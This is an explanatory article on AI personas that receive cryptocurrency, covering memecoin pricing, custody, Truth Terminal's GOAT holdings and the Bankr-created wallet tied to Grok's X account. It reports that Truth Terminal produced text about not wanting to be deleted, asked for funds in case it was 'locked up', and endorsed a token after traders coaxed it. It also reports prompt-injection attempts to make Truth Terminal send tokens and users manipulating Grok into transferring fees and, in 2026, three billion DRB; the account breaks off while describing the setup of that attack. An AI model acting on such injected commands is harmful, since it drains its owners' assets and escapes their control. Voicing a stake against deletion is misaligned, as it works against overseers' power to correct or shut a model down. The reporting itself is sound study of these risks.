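# AI systems that receive money and assets from the public

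## How an AI account comes to hold money

Since 2024, members of the public have sent cryptocurrency, trading fees, subscriptions and donations to AI personas. An AI persona is an AI system presented under its own name and character, usually through a social media account or a video stream. Each persona has an operator, the person or company that runs the system and can change or stop it. Much of the cryptocurrency has been memecoins, which are tokens based on a joke, person or trend that give holders no claim on any business. Some personas' holdings have been worth millions of dollars at market prices. The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X that received a grant from the investor Marc Andreessen before strangers began sending it tokens.

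A stranger can send tokens to the address that a chatbot's followers know as the chatbot's own. The transfer lowers one entry in a public ledger and raises another, and nobody on the receiving side has to do anything. The chatbot may have no information about the transfer, since a language model has access to a balance only when the operator's software puts it into the model's input. Anyone can look up the transfer, so the sender can tell possible buyers that a famous account holds the token. Whether the chatbot is richer in any useful sense depends on who can move the tokens and how much they would sell for.

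### Addresses, keys and custody

A blockchain is a ledger, with identical copies kept on many computers. It records the balance of each address, a string of characters that software computes from a public key. Each public key is paired with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from the address. A wallet is software that holds private keys; the tokens exist only as ledger entries. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, written by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the public key to an email address and the private key to a password. It also points out that a private key, unlike a password, cannot be changed or replaced, so an owner who loses it loses access to the assets permanently.

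To send tokens, the holder signs an instruction with the private key of the sending address. The computers that keep the ledger check the signature and the balance, then update both entries. The recipient's key is not used. On Solana, a blockchain with a large memecoin trade, a wallet needs a separate account for each kind of token. Solana's *Associated Token Account* documentation explains that the sender can open that account for the recipient, and that it then belongs to the recipient's wallet as fully as if the recipient had opened it. The developers mention airdrops, unsolicited transfers that promote a token, as one reason for the arrangement. By contrast, according to Hedera's *Token Airdrops*, a token sent on the Hedera network to an address with no free slot for it stays pending until the recipient claims it. Engineers chose to allow receipt without consent, and most of the cases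 in this field depend on that choice.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe two more properties. Addresses are pseudonymous, so the ledger shows every payment but not the name of the person, company or program that holds the key. Transfers are final because no bank can reverse them. Outsiders have little control, and it lies mainly with exchanges, where people turn tokens into ordinary money, and with services that keep keys for their customers.

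Custody, the holding of private keys, determines who can spend an account's assets. An operator may keep the key in a personal wallet and sign each transfer by hand, or a company may hold it on the operator's behalf. The operator may also store the key on the server where the AI system runs, so that the system's software can sign without anyone's approval. In that case the operator can normally still read and use the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of wallet designs, describes systems that divide signing power among several devices so that none holds the whole key. It also describes systems that seal the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps secrets out of reach of the machine's owner. All of these arrangements can look the same from outside. A post in which a persona mentions "my wallet" is not evidence of who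 holds the key, and holding the key does not establish title, the legal ownership of the asset.

### Four routes, and one that differs

The simplest route is a direct gift, where someone who likes a persona, or wants something from it, sends tokens to its address. The sender needs only the address, so if an operator publishes one for fans to send tips, people promoting a token can use it too.

An allocation is a share of a token's total supply that goes to a chosen wallet, usually at launch. Launching a token has become very easy. Bankr, for example, creates tokens for users who ask in a chat window or a post on X. According to Bankr's *How Do I Launch a Token?*, the supply is fixed at 100 billion tokens. By default, 85% goes into a trading pool and 15% to the wallet that will receive the token's fees. That wallet gets its share gradually over two years, with nothing in the first 30 days.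 A persona whose wallet receives the fees can therefore be allocated 15 billion tokens even if it has no followers.

A creator fee is a cut of each trade, paid automatically to an address that the launcher named, so it depends on trading and not on the token's price. Under Bankr's terms, each trade carries a 1.2% fee and the creator receives 95% of it, so a million dollars of trading yields $11,400. Rates vary widely. Pump.fun, the largest memecoin launch platform on Solana, introduced creator payments on its own exchange in May 2025 at a rate of 0.05%, according to The Block's *Pump.Fun’s DEX PumpSwap introduces revenue-sharing for token creators* (2025). At that rate, a million dollars of trading yields $500. Critics objected at the time that the scheme rewarded creators who abandon their buyers. Creators receive the fee whether people are buying or selling, so they can earn a lot from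 a token that collapses amid heavy trading.

On Bags, another Solana platform, whoever launches a token can direct a share of the fees to someone else by entering that account's username on X, TikTok, Kick or GitHub, and the platform looks up the wallet that goes with it. The sample code in Bags' *Launch Token with Shared Fees* assigns 90% of the shared fees to the username "elonmusk". Another Bags guide, *Customize Token Fees*, gives the example of a 2% trading fee, of which 1% goes to the platform, 0.25% to the person who launched the token and 0.75% to the recipients that person chose. A stranger can therefore direct income to a persona's account and then advertise the token as supporting the persona. Creator fees also tend to be more useful to the recipient than gifted memecoins, because they arrive at least partly in an established asset, such as Solana's own currency or a form of ether,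 which the recipient can sell without sharply lowering its price. Bankr markets them as a "Self-Funding Loop" that pays for the computing an AI agent uses.

The fourth route, platform payments, involves no blockchain. Viewers buy subscriptions or donate through a streaming or fundraising site, which takes any share it is owed and passes the rest to the account holder or a charity. A person or organisation has agreed to the site's terms and supplied the bank details, so it is usually clear who can spend the money. This is one reason these payments have attracted less comment than the tokens.

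All four routes differ from delegated funds, which a person deliberately gives an AI system to use for a purpose that person has set. Marino and Juels list several products of this kind, in which an agent buys things for a consumer through existing payment networks or bank accounts. These agents act on behalf of a person, called the principal, and designers can build around that person's wishes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that a key that gives its holder unlimited power is a poor fit for such agents and recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a means of emergency revocation. *AESP* (2026), another proposal, describes a system built to let an agent transact at machine speed within limits set by its human principal, and to refer anything the limits do not permit to that person.

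When the money comes from the public, no one acts as the principal. Senders may have many different purposes, or none beyond raising a token's price, and few of them can set a cap or take the money back. An operator can impose the same limits voluntarily, but whether one does depends on the operator's character and prudence.

### Paper value and the promoter's motive

Reports about a persona's wealth usually give its paper value, which is the number of tokens it holds multiplied by the last market price. For a memecoin, this figure can be several times what selling the tokens would bring in.

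Many memecoins trade against an automated pool, which holds a reserve of the token and a reserve of something more widely accepted, treated here as dollars for simplicity. Uniswap, one of the main exchanges of this type, gives the pricing rule as *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* is the number of tokens in the pool, *y* is the amount of money, and *k* is a constant. Ignoring fees, a pool with 10 million tokens and $100,000 has a price of one cent per token and a *k* of 10¹². If a persona's wallet holds 50 million tokens, worth $500,000 at that price, and its operator sells them all, the pool ends up with 60 million tokens. To keep the product at 10¹², the pool's dollars must fall to about $16,700, so the seller receives about $83,300. In general, a seller of *n* tokens receives *y* × *n* / (*x* + *n*), which is always less than the *y* dollars in the pool, however many tokens are sold.

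| Tokens sold | Paper value | Proceeds | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $9,091 | $0.0083 |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.0025 |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $83,333 | $0.0003 |
| 100 million | $1,000,000 | $90,909 | $0.0001 |

Several features of actual markets narrow the gap between paper value and proceeds. Newer Uniswap pools apply the formula within price ranges that the suppliers of money choose, a token may trade in several places at once, and new buyers may refill the pool between a patient seller's sales. The gap still rarely closes for a holder whose stake is larger than the pool.

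The same rule lets a small purchase raise the price sharply. In the example pool, a $10,000 purchase raises the price by 21%, which adds $105,000 to the paper value of the 50 million tokens in the persona's wallet. An AI described in headlines as a millionaire may therefore owe much of its paper wealth to a few thousand dollars spent by other people. People exploit this. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) followed memecoins for three months and identified 707 that had more than doubled in price; 82.6% showed evidence of manipulation, which included small, well-placed purchases of this sort and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to simulate demand.

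Promoters also give tokens away because the gift can raise the price of the tokens they keep. Suppose a promoter has 50 million tokens, which would bring $83,300 in the example pool, and sends 5 million of them to a popular AI persona. The persona posts about the token, or the promoter just points to the transfer, and newcomers spend $100,000 on it. The pool now holds 5 million tokens and $200,000, and the price has quadrupled. The promoter sells the remaining 45 million for $180,000, more than twice what the full holding would have brought before the gift. Nearly all of that gain comes from the newcomers. The plan works only if the persona keeps its tokens until the promoter has sold. If its operator sold the 5 million tokens first, they would bring $100,000, and the promoter would then get about $81,800, slightly less than the full holding would have brought at the start.

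Promoters tried giving tokens to a human before they tried it with AI systems. In August 2020, the pseudonymous founder of the memecoin Shiba Inu gave half the supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. Other creators also sent him their coins. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they meant the transfers as a publicity stunt and assumed he would never cash out. In May 2021, Buterin gave 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other tokens, to a relief fund for India's COVID-19 crisis. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, put the estimated value at $1.2 billion and reported that the coin's price then fell by 33%, apparently because people expected the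 fund to sell, which it had not yet done. The head of one exchange told them that the real dollar amount was "likely much lower", because the market was too thin to absorb so many coins.

The effect of an endorsement on a token's price is harder to establish. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) lists celebrity endorsement as a driver of memecoin prices, along with social media activity and community hype. *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025) cites a study by White and Wilkoff, who found that endorsements helped new tokens meet higher fundraising goals. Their study covered celebrity endorsements of tokens with a stated use on some platform, so extending the finding to chatbots and memecoins is an inference, though a reasonable one, and promoters act as if it is true.

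### What a wallet adds

Companies that build wallets for AI agents often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The word can describe a system that chooses what to say, one that moves money without human approval, or one that runs on machines no one can switch off. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A chatbot may write all its own posts while its operator signs every payment, and a ten-line script with no AI can pay a bill each month without human approval. Lobstar Wilde, an agent that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, could move money unsupervised, but its operator may still have been able to shut it down.

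*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines the two technologies, lists the claim that a wallet makes an AI agent more autonomous among its misconceptions. It distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", a system's capacity to act on its own perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", its resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet increases neither, because it doesn't make the model more intelligent and administrators can still turn off the server. A wallet does let an agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, but this automation doesn't require a blockchain, since AI agents already use conventional financial services through software. Allen and colleagues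 do grant blockchains one advantage, that a payment network without a central gatekeeper can treat an agent's transactions exactly as it treats a person's.

That concession matters more to Marino and Juels, who are concerned with harm. An operator who switches off an agent cannot recall what it has already sent, and no bank can freeze an ordinary blockchain address. A wallet can therefore make the consequences of an agent's actions harder to stop, even when the agent is easy to switch off.

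*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) makes the opposing case. It agrees that present-day agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, but treats this dependence as the defect to fix. Any program can generate a key pair without a passport or a sponsor, so Xu argues that blockchains provide the basis for "genuine agent autonomy", with AI systems as economic peers of humans. Xu is right about access, because a bank will not open an account for a chatbot, while a blockchain account requires no one's approval. But Xu's design needs far more than a key pair, including protected hardware to keep the agent's secrets and a market in which agents rent computing power from many suppliers and pay from their own wallets. Without those additions, the agent runs on a server that its operator can shut down, and the operator can usually read its private key.

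## Truth Terminal and the tokens sent to it

Truth Terminal became famous in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire, but it could not spend the money itself because its operator, Andy Ayrey, held the keys. Strangers had made tokens about the text the model produced and sent some of them to an address Ayrey controlled. Ayrey also had a say in which posts appeared, and much of the argument about the case is over how much influence he had.

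### How Ayrey trained the bot

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information, a technology news site. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* begins its timeline of the affair in March 2024, when he launched Infinite Backrooms, in which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, talked to each other with no human taking part. Ayrey put the conversations on a website. Pirate Wires, an online magazine that later interviewed him, counts about 9,000. In one, the models made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from early internet shock sites.

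Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, began as an attempt to automate Andy Ayrey's side of his conversations with Claude. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes it as a version of Llama 70B, a model that anyone can download. Ayrey fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller body of text, in this case those conversations. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he put the amount of text at perhaps 500 megabytes.

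Ayrey told Pirate Wires that an error in his code gave far too much weight in training to moments when something he said had made Claude refuse a request. Those moments made up most of the training data, so the model imitated Ayrey at his most provocative. It wrote like an attention-seeking teenager on an old web forum and kept returning to the goatse religion. It also produced text about not wanting Ayrey to delete it. Nobody had trained the model to make money, and the goatse theme that later gave a token its name came from Ayrey's data and his coding error.

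Ayrey gave the model an account on X in June or July 2024 (sources differ). The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week, according to Pirate Wires. His software showed the model a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages. Strangers could therefore influence its posts by writing to it, which became important once some of them had tokens to sell.

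### Andreessen's $50,000

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 he negotiated with it in public. Squiffs quotes the account's requests in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*: $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", meaning adjustments to the model, and $20,000 to $30,000 as a financial cushion in case it got "locked up" or could no longer earn. Pirate Wires reports that it also asked for a new processor. Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin, and the account accepted on condition that any money-making fit its "core goals", which were fart jokes, poetry and thinking about goatse.

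Ayrey confirmed that the bitcoin had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Squiffs calls it a one-time grant and mentions no repayment, ownership stake or spending schedule. The payment resembled delegated funds in that both sides had discussed what the money was for. But the purposes came from the bot's posts, and Andreessen kept no means of enforcing them. In practice, he had given money to an artist's project on the understanding that Ayrey would spend it roughly as the bot had proposed.

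The account also pitched a token to Andreessen. Only people who had interacted with the bot enough would be able to buy the token, so users pestered the bot in the hope of qualifying. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a summary of a podcast episode, says that the grant sparked the ambition to launch a token. International Business Times lists a token launch among the projects the grant was meant to support, which suggests that the idea came first. No official token followed that summer, and somebody else created the token that made the bot rich.

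### GOAT

In October 2024 the account posted about a "new species of goatse" named Goatseus Maximus and said it would keep writing about it until it existed. Around 10 October an anonymous person launched a token of that name, with the ticker GOAT, on Pump.fun. Its market capitalisation, the price of one token multiplied by the total supply, started at about $4,000.

Ayrey denied creating GOAT. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he might do something similar, but that is weak evidence that he launched the token in October, and Lazar attributes the token to an unknown person. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain analytics company Arkham, reports that Andreessen also denied owning GOAT or having any connection with it.

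Squiffs describes how traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the account into talking about the token, until it posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". By then the token's market capitalisation had reached $19 million. The Information says that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey, which is compatible with Squiffs's account because the prompting came from the token's owners. Ayrey complained at the time that all of the model's likely continuations were "coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it received messages.

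On 12 October an X user asked Truth Terminal's account for a Solana address where people could send GOAT, and it replied with one. Truth Terminal could only generate text, so the address most likely came from Ayrey, who later wrote that he managed the wallet, or from software he had set up. Arkham's claim that the user prompted the bot to create a wallet is therefore unlikely. About 1.93 million GOAT soon arrived at the address, according to both Arkham and Lazar.

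Unchained, a crypto news site, reported a token price of 70 cents and a market capitalisation of $711 million on 24 October, which implies a supply of about one billion tokens. The bot's wallet held roughly 0.2% of them, so nearly all the gains went to other people.

### Whether the bot made the money

A widely shared post that month presented the affair as an early version of an AI takeover story, in which a goal-driven model charms people into giving it resources. Sceptics responded almost at once, and most of their objections hold up. GOAT's market capitalisation, $150 million when the post spread, was a paper value, not money anyone had earned. The bot did not launch GOAT, and the tokens in its wallet were gifts, not returns from investing Andreessen's bitcoin. People found the account funny, made coins about it and sent it some, which is much better evidence of how crypto traders behave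 than of what language models can do.

The sceptics' explanation leaves out the effect of the bot's posts. GOAT's buyers wanted an endorsement because they expected it to raise the price, and the token rose as the posts appeared. Ayrey also told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, by being funny and memorable, to act on its behalf, including by setting up its X account. But text can influence people even if its source planned nothing, and a model trained on Ayrey's jokes was likely to appeal to him. Andreessen's grant fits the takeover story best, because the account named sums and received money. Even so, Andreessen had approached an account he knew to be a bot, apparently for amusement.

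Lazar accepts that humans were involved throughout. GOAT took off through a chain that included another AI account called Fi, swarms of bots that promote coins on X, and human traders. Lazar worries that the combined behaviour of such a crowd is hard to predict, even when no member is especially capable. This worry holds despite the sceptics' objections, because it does not depend on Truth Terminal having had a plan.

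### Hundreds of other tokens

Once the wallet's address was public, promoters sent tokens to it. Within two weeks of the launch of GOAT, it had received more than 300 different tokens, most with no real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard where promoters could advertise for little more than the cost of a transfer. Promoters also wrote to the account constantly. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced its exchanges about crypto.

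The largest early gift was half the supply of a coin called SCOOP. Fans searching the logs of the Claude conversations had found an outline for the coin, in which a character named Tim asks to hold 50% of the supply. Somebody launched SCOOP and sent that share to Truth Terminal's wallet. The tokens were worth more than $7 million on paper one morning in late October and $4.4 million later that day, though no one could have sold half the supply for either sum.

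Fartcoin, another token themed on the bot's posts, reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, compared with a peak of $1.3 billion for GOAT, according to Pirate Wires. By then the wallet held more than 500 tokens, worth a combined $43 million at market prices, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*.

| Date | What the wallet held | Paper value | Reported by |
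|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT and a few other tokens | $656,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT, at 52 cents each | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 24 October 2024 | GOAT worth $1.4 million, other tokens worth $8 million | $9.4 million | Unchained |
| January 2025 | More than 500 tokens | $43 million | Vasileva |

Every figure in the table is a paper value, and none includes Andreessen's bitcoin, which belongs to a different blockchain. Some of the holdings were much easier to sell near their paper value than others. In October 2024, Lazar thought so many people were trading GOAT that a good part of the wallet's stake could probably be sold without moving the price. Later numbers support this. Traders exchanged about $408 million of GOAT on 27 November, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*, and at that day's price the wallet's 1.93 million tokens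 were worth $1.6 million, or 0.4% of the volume. Some of that volume may have been wash trading, but the stake would still be a small share even if much of it was.

Vasileva attributes more than $25 million of the $43 million to a single token, BORI, and says that selling the gifted tokens would more or less kill the projects behind them. The token counts may contain errors. Vasileva gives a Fartcoin balance of 5.1 billion at $1.45 each, worth $7.41 million, but that price and total imply a balance of 5.1 million. Vasileva also gives the BORI holding as 90,000 tokens, which implies a price of nearly $280 each. That count may be a thousand times too low, in which case the price was about 28 cents.

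### How much of the output was the model's own

Around 20 October, GOAT's price plunged after someone noticed a spelling mistake in one of the account's posts and concluded that a human had written the post. Buyers evidently thought they were paying for a token with a real AI behind it. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X, because it began to imitate what it read. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he also said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not put messages into its prompts.

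Even if that is true, Ayrey can still have a large role. A language model run several times on the same text will produce different continuations. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among these continuations, finds the salient parts and generates more text from them, working towards whatever is new. If he chose among four continuations at each of five points, the model would have generated every word, but he would have selected one of 1,024 possible texts.

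Lazar also reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts, let sexual ones through and chose which messages the bot would answer. Ayrey himself mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". These remarks rule out the stronger claim, in IQ.wiki's encyclopedia entry *Andy Ayrey*, that the bot ran its account without human involvement. They don't show that Ayrey steered it towards GOAT. Checking that would require comparing the published posts with the ones he rejected.

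An episode three days after the typo shows why traders cared. The account posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet, and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help set up one that the bot would control. Conor Grogan, also of Coinbase, had offered help with a wallet in July. The account ignored Armstrong's offer and asked him about the species of "Russell", apparently his dog. The price of a little-known token called RUSSELL then jumped. Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* reports that a trader made a large purchase in the minutes before the post and sold as the price rose.

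The timing is suspicious, but it does not show who made the trade. The buyer may have seen the post before it went out, or may have been a gambler who saw Armstrong enter the conversation and knew that traders had already made tokens out of two of his cats. Protos stresses that Ayrey operated the account, which gave him the opportunity to know about the post in advance, but it offers no evidence that he or anyone close to him made the purchase. The same risk exists with any persona whose operator sees posts before the public does, even if the operator is honest.

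### Ayrey's keys and Ayrey's tokens

It was much clearer who controlled the money. Ayrey wrote on X in October 2024 that he managed the wallet. Many people tried prompt injection, writing messages they hoped the bot would treat as instructions to send them its tokens. Lazar calls these attempts pointless, because the bot could act only through Ayrey. This arrangement left one person in charge of everything strangers had sent, but it also protected the tokens from the bot's suggestibility, which the endorsement of GOAT had just demonstrated. Ayrey was in no hurry to change it. In a post that IQ.wiki reproduces, he described giving the bot the power to make transactions as the least interesting part of the project.

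Ayrey also received GOAT. On 21 October he disclosed that he held 1.25 million tokens, which some retellings wrongly give as the bot's balance. He said that they were gifts, that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and that he had made no trades since the excitement began. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* quotes him explaining that he knew too much about how the bot worked to trade fairly. On paper, the holding was worth about $490,000 at the time of The Defiant's report and more than $800,000 by 25 October.

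Ayrey deserves credit for the disclosure, which also made his conflict of interest clear. Every ten-cent rise in GOAT added $125,000 to the paper value of his tokens, and he helped choose posts for an account that could move the price. His promise not to trade removed the quickest way to profit, but he still had a stake in the price, and the promise did not bind the friends and researchers to whom he had given tokens.

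He separately promised to transfer the bot's wallet to a legal entity ("trust or similar") designed to meet the bot's needs, and to leave the token holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place. Promoters had the same reason to welcome this as Shiba Inu's founder had to hope that Buterin would not sell.

Late in October, someone took over Ayrey's personal X account and made thousands of dollars by using it to promote other coins. According to Pirate Wires, the hijacker was a man in Australia who lost the money in online casinos. The takeover did not in itself expose the bot's tokens, because access to an X account does not provide a wallet's private keys. But it showed that thieves had noticed Ayrey when one person's keys protected a wallet worth millions on paper.

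Ayrey made several security upgrades in the following weeks. On 27 November he announced the last, a move of all the funds to what he called a globally distributed multisig address. A multisig (multi-signature) wallet releases tokens only when a set number of keyholders sign, such as three out of five, so a thief who steals one key cannot move the tokens. It also prevents any one keyholder from acting alone, provided that different people hold the keys. CoinGape's report does not name the keyholders or give the number of signatures required. Ayrey repeated that balances would stay public and that the wallet would not trade before "a clear public statement on wallet governance".

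### The Fartcoin sale

The wallet made its first large sale at around midday GMT on 21 January 2025, according to CoinGape. The sale was over the counter, meaning that the buyer and seller agreed terms privately instead of trading on an exchange. Vasileva reports that the wallet sold 15 million Fartcoin, worth about $21.8 million at the price of $1.45 that she gives for 23 January. She does not give the sum paid, and buyers of large blocks often get a discount. She says in one place that the deal covered all of the bot's Fartcoin and in another that it covered most of it. The 5.1 million tokens that remained fit the second description.

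Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens for the long term, so that they would not reach the open market too quickly. The proceeds went towards buying more GOAT, which the wallet would also keep. Ayrey had discussed managing the assets with what ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) calls the bot's financial committee. A private sale made sense because selling 15 million tokens on exchanges could have hurt other Fartcoin holders. But Vasileva mentions no lock on the tokens or penalty for selling early that would enforce the buyer's promise to hold.

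She argues that the sale disproved a common belief that tokens sent to AI personas would not be sold. Humans control the wallets and can sell whatever promoters send. Donors who expected the tokens to be held permanently had only Ayrey's public promises, not an agreement, and the dates raise some doubt about those promises. ChainCatcher reported his post about the foundation and the sale on 23 January, two days after the transaction. Unless he had published a governance statement in the weeks before, the tokens were sold before he gave any public explanation.

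A wallet under Ayrey's influence was now using the proceeds to buy GOAT, which he also owned, so he had a personal interest in its price. Coinlive reported that after his announcement GOAT stood at 35.7 cents, up 31% from a day earlier. If he still had all 1.25 million of his tokens, the rise added about $105,000 to their paper value. There is no sign that he sold any. CoinGape reports that he committed in the same post to donating his GOAT when circumstances allowed, but gave no date. A donation would resolve the conflict of interest.

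A large holder also swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT on the open market. Vasileva says that many people attributed the swap to someone connected with Truth Terminal. Her other figures partly support this, since she puts the bot's GOAT at about 0.5% of the supply, or five million tokens, which is exactly the original 1.93 million plus 3.07 million. The match could be a coincidence, because the 0.5% is rounded and the wallet may have bought its GOAT in some other way.

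### The foundation

Ayrey announced in the same month that he had set up a foundation to hold all the wallets and intellectual property connected with Truth Terminal. In the translation Coinlive published, he called it a short-term arrangement, a kind of "guardianship" or "custody", to protect the bot from interference and help it pursue its goals while it still needed humans. The ultimate aim was to make Truth Terminal a sovereign, independent entity. Pirate Wires adds that the foundation lets the AI enter contracts with help from human custodians. Legally, the foundation would presumably be the party to any such contract, and its custodians would use the bot's output as a guide.

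Ayrey also had a more ordinary, tax-related reason to want a separate entity. According to Vasileva, lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill based on the assets' paper value. If a tax authority treated the gifts as his income at their market price on the day they arrived, he could owe more than he could ever sell the tokens for. This gives an operator a financial motive to say that the money belongs to the bot, whether or not they believe the bot is independent.

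The bot's own statements also complicate the plan. Ayrey's research company, Upward Spiral, had begun working to make the model more generous and cooperative, and Pirate Wires reported in March 2025 that the bot was now repeatedly offering him all its memecoin money. A foundation that treated the model's output as its wishes would have grounds to pay the man who trained it. Guarding against that requires custodians who can refuse to make such payments, and neither Pirate Wires nor Vasileva names the people who run the foundation or says which country's law governs it.

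Ayrey's announcement describes what he intended the foundation to do, but it does not establish that every wallet passed to it or that its custodians can act against his wishes. The values from January 2025 also can't be used to estimate what the holdings are worth in late 2026, given how quickly SCOOP lost a third of its price. Anyone can look up the current balance of the address Ayrey published in November 2024, but not who its signers are or whom they answer to.

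## The wallet attached to Grok's X account

Truth Terminal could act only through Andy Ayrey, so strangers could persuade it to praise a token but not to send them one. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a wallet that could send tokens without a human intermediary. Bankr, the token-launching service, had created the wallet automatically, and Bankr's software could act on commands in Grok's public posts. On 4 May 2026 someone used such a command to take three billion tokens.

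### How Bankr created it

To trade through Bankr, a user on X tags @bankrbot and writes in ordinary English what to buy, sell or send, and Bankr's software carries out the order. Users don't have to install a wallet first. Privy, which supplies the wallets, explains in *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) that its system creates a "server wallet" for an X account as soon as the account interacts with @bankrbot. The wallet runs on company servers rather than on the user's phone or browser, and Bankr's bot can make transactions from it on the user's behalf.

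This design is tolerable for a person's account because normally only the owner can post from it, so a post is fair evidence of what the owner wants. But Grok's account replies to people who tag it in public threads, often with text they have asked it to write. If Bankr treats each reply as an order from the account's owner, anyone who can get Grok to write a particular sentence has some power over the wallet.

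According to the blogger mleejr's *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, Grok's official account appeared on X on the evening of 6 March 2025. It had a token by early the next morning. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reports that a user called domin asked Grok for a name and ticker for a token to be launched with Bankr. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot and DRB, on the grounds that they were short, memorable and suited to the bot's "financial focus". Bankr then used a system called Clanker to launch DRB on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase. The creator fees went to a new wallet for Grok's account.

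Accounts differ on who launched the token. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user deployed it after Grok suggested the name. Privy says Grok prompted Bankr to set up a wallet and launched DRB to raise money for relief of the US national debt. The exchange offers little evidence that Grok had such a plan, since domin brought up the token and Grok's quoted explanation concerns only the qualities of the name. But the fees went to Grok's wallet rather than domin's, which suggests that Bankr's software treated Grok's reply as the launch request. If so, Grok got a wallet and an income by answering a question about names, without anyone at xAI having to agree to either.

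### Fees and tokens in the wallet

DRB reached a market capitalisation of $38 million within three days, and Privy counted 96,000 traders in under two weeks. Users later launched at least 16 more tokens with names they got from Grok. Clanker puts a token's whole supply into a trading pool at launch, so Grok's wallet received no DRB at that point. It earned fees on trades, partly in DRB and partly in wrapped ether, a form of Ethereum's currency that trading pools can handle.

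Peaster reports that the first loss came on launch day, when a user manipulated Grok into handing over about four ether in fees. Bankr's co-founder, 0xDeployer, announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok to protect its future fees. Fees kept arriving, but Grok could no longer spend them by posting. *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes these events as a hazard rather than an incident, although money had already been lost.

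| Date | What the wallet had received or held | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | More than $200,000 in fees | Base, quoted by ForkLog |
| After three days of trading | $270,000 in fees | Bankr's developer, quoted by ForkLog |
| 14 March 2025 | More than $600,000 in fees since Bankr stopped answering Grok | Peaster |
| 31 March 2025 | Almost $1 million in fees; about 1.2% of all DRB | mleejr |
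| 4 May 2026 | At least 3 billion DRB, or 3% of the supply | Inferred from the transfer |

The dollar figures are running totals of fees, not balances, and the fees paid in DRB lost most of their value. FXEmpire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics* gives a supply of 100 billion, so 1.2% was 1.2 billion tokens. These would have been worth $456,000 on paper at DRB's peak and about $70,000 at the price reported for the May 2026 theft. The wallet must have gained at least another 1.8 billion DRB in the intervening 13 months, from fees or gifts.

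Nobody settled what the money was for. In March 2025 0xDeployer recommended "buy-and-burns", using the fees to buy DRB on the market and then destroying it. This would have supported DRB's price, but Peaster considered it an open question whether X's team would respond at all. mleejr pointed out that xAI could sell the ether without hurting DRB's price. He also asked whether xAI would guard Grok's X account well enough, since its login details were the wallet's only protection, though the attacker ultimately did not need them.

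### The transfer of 4 May 2026

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT (non-fungible token), a unique token that can serve as a membership card. The wallet had limited powers by default, and the membership reportedly extended them to transfers.

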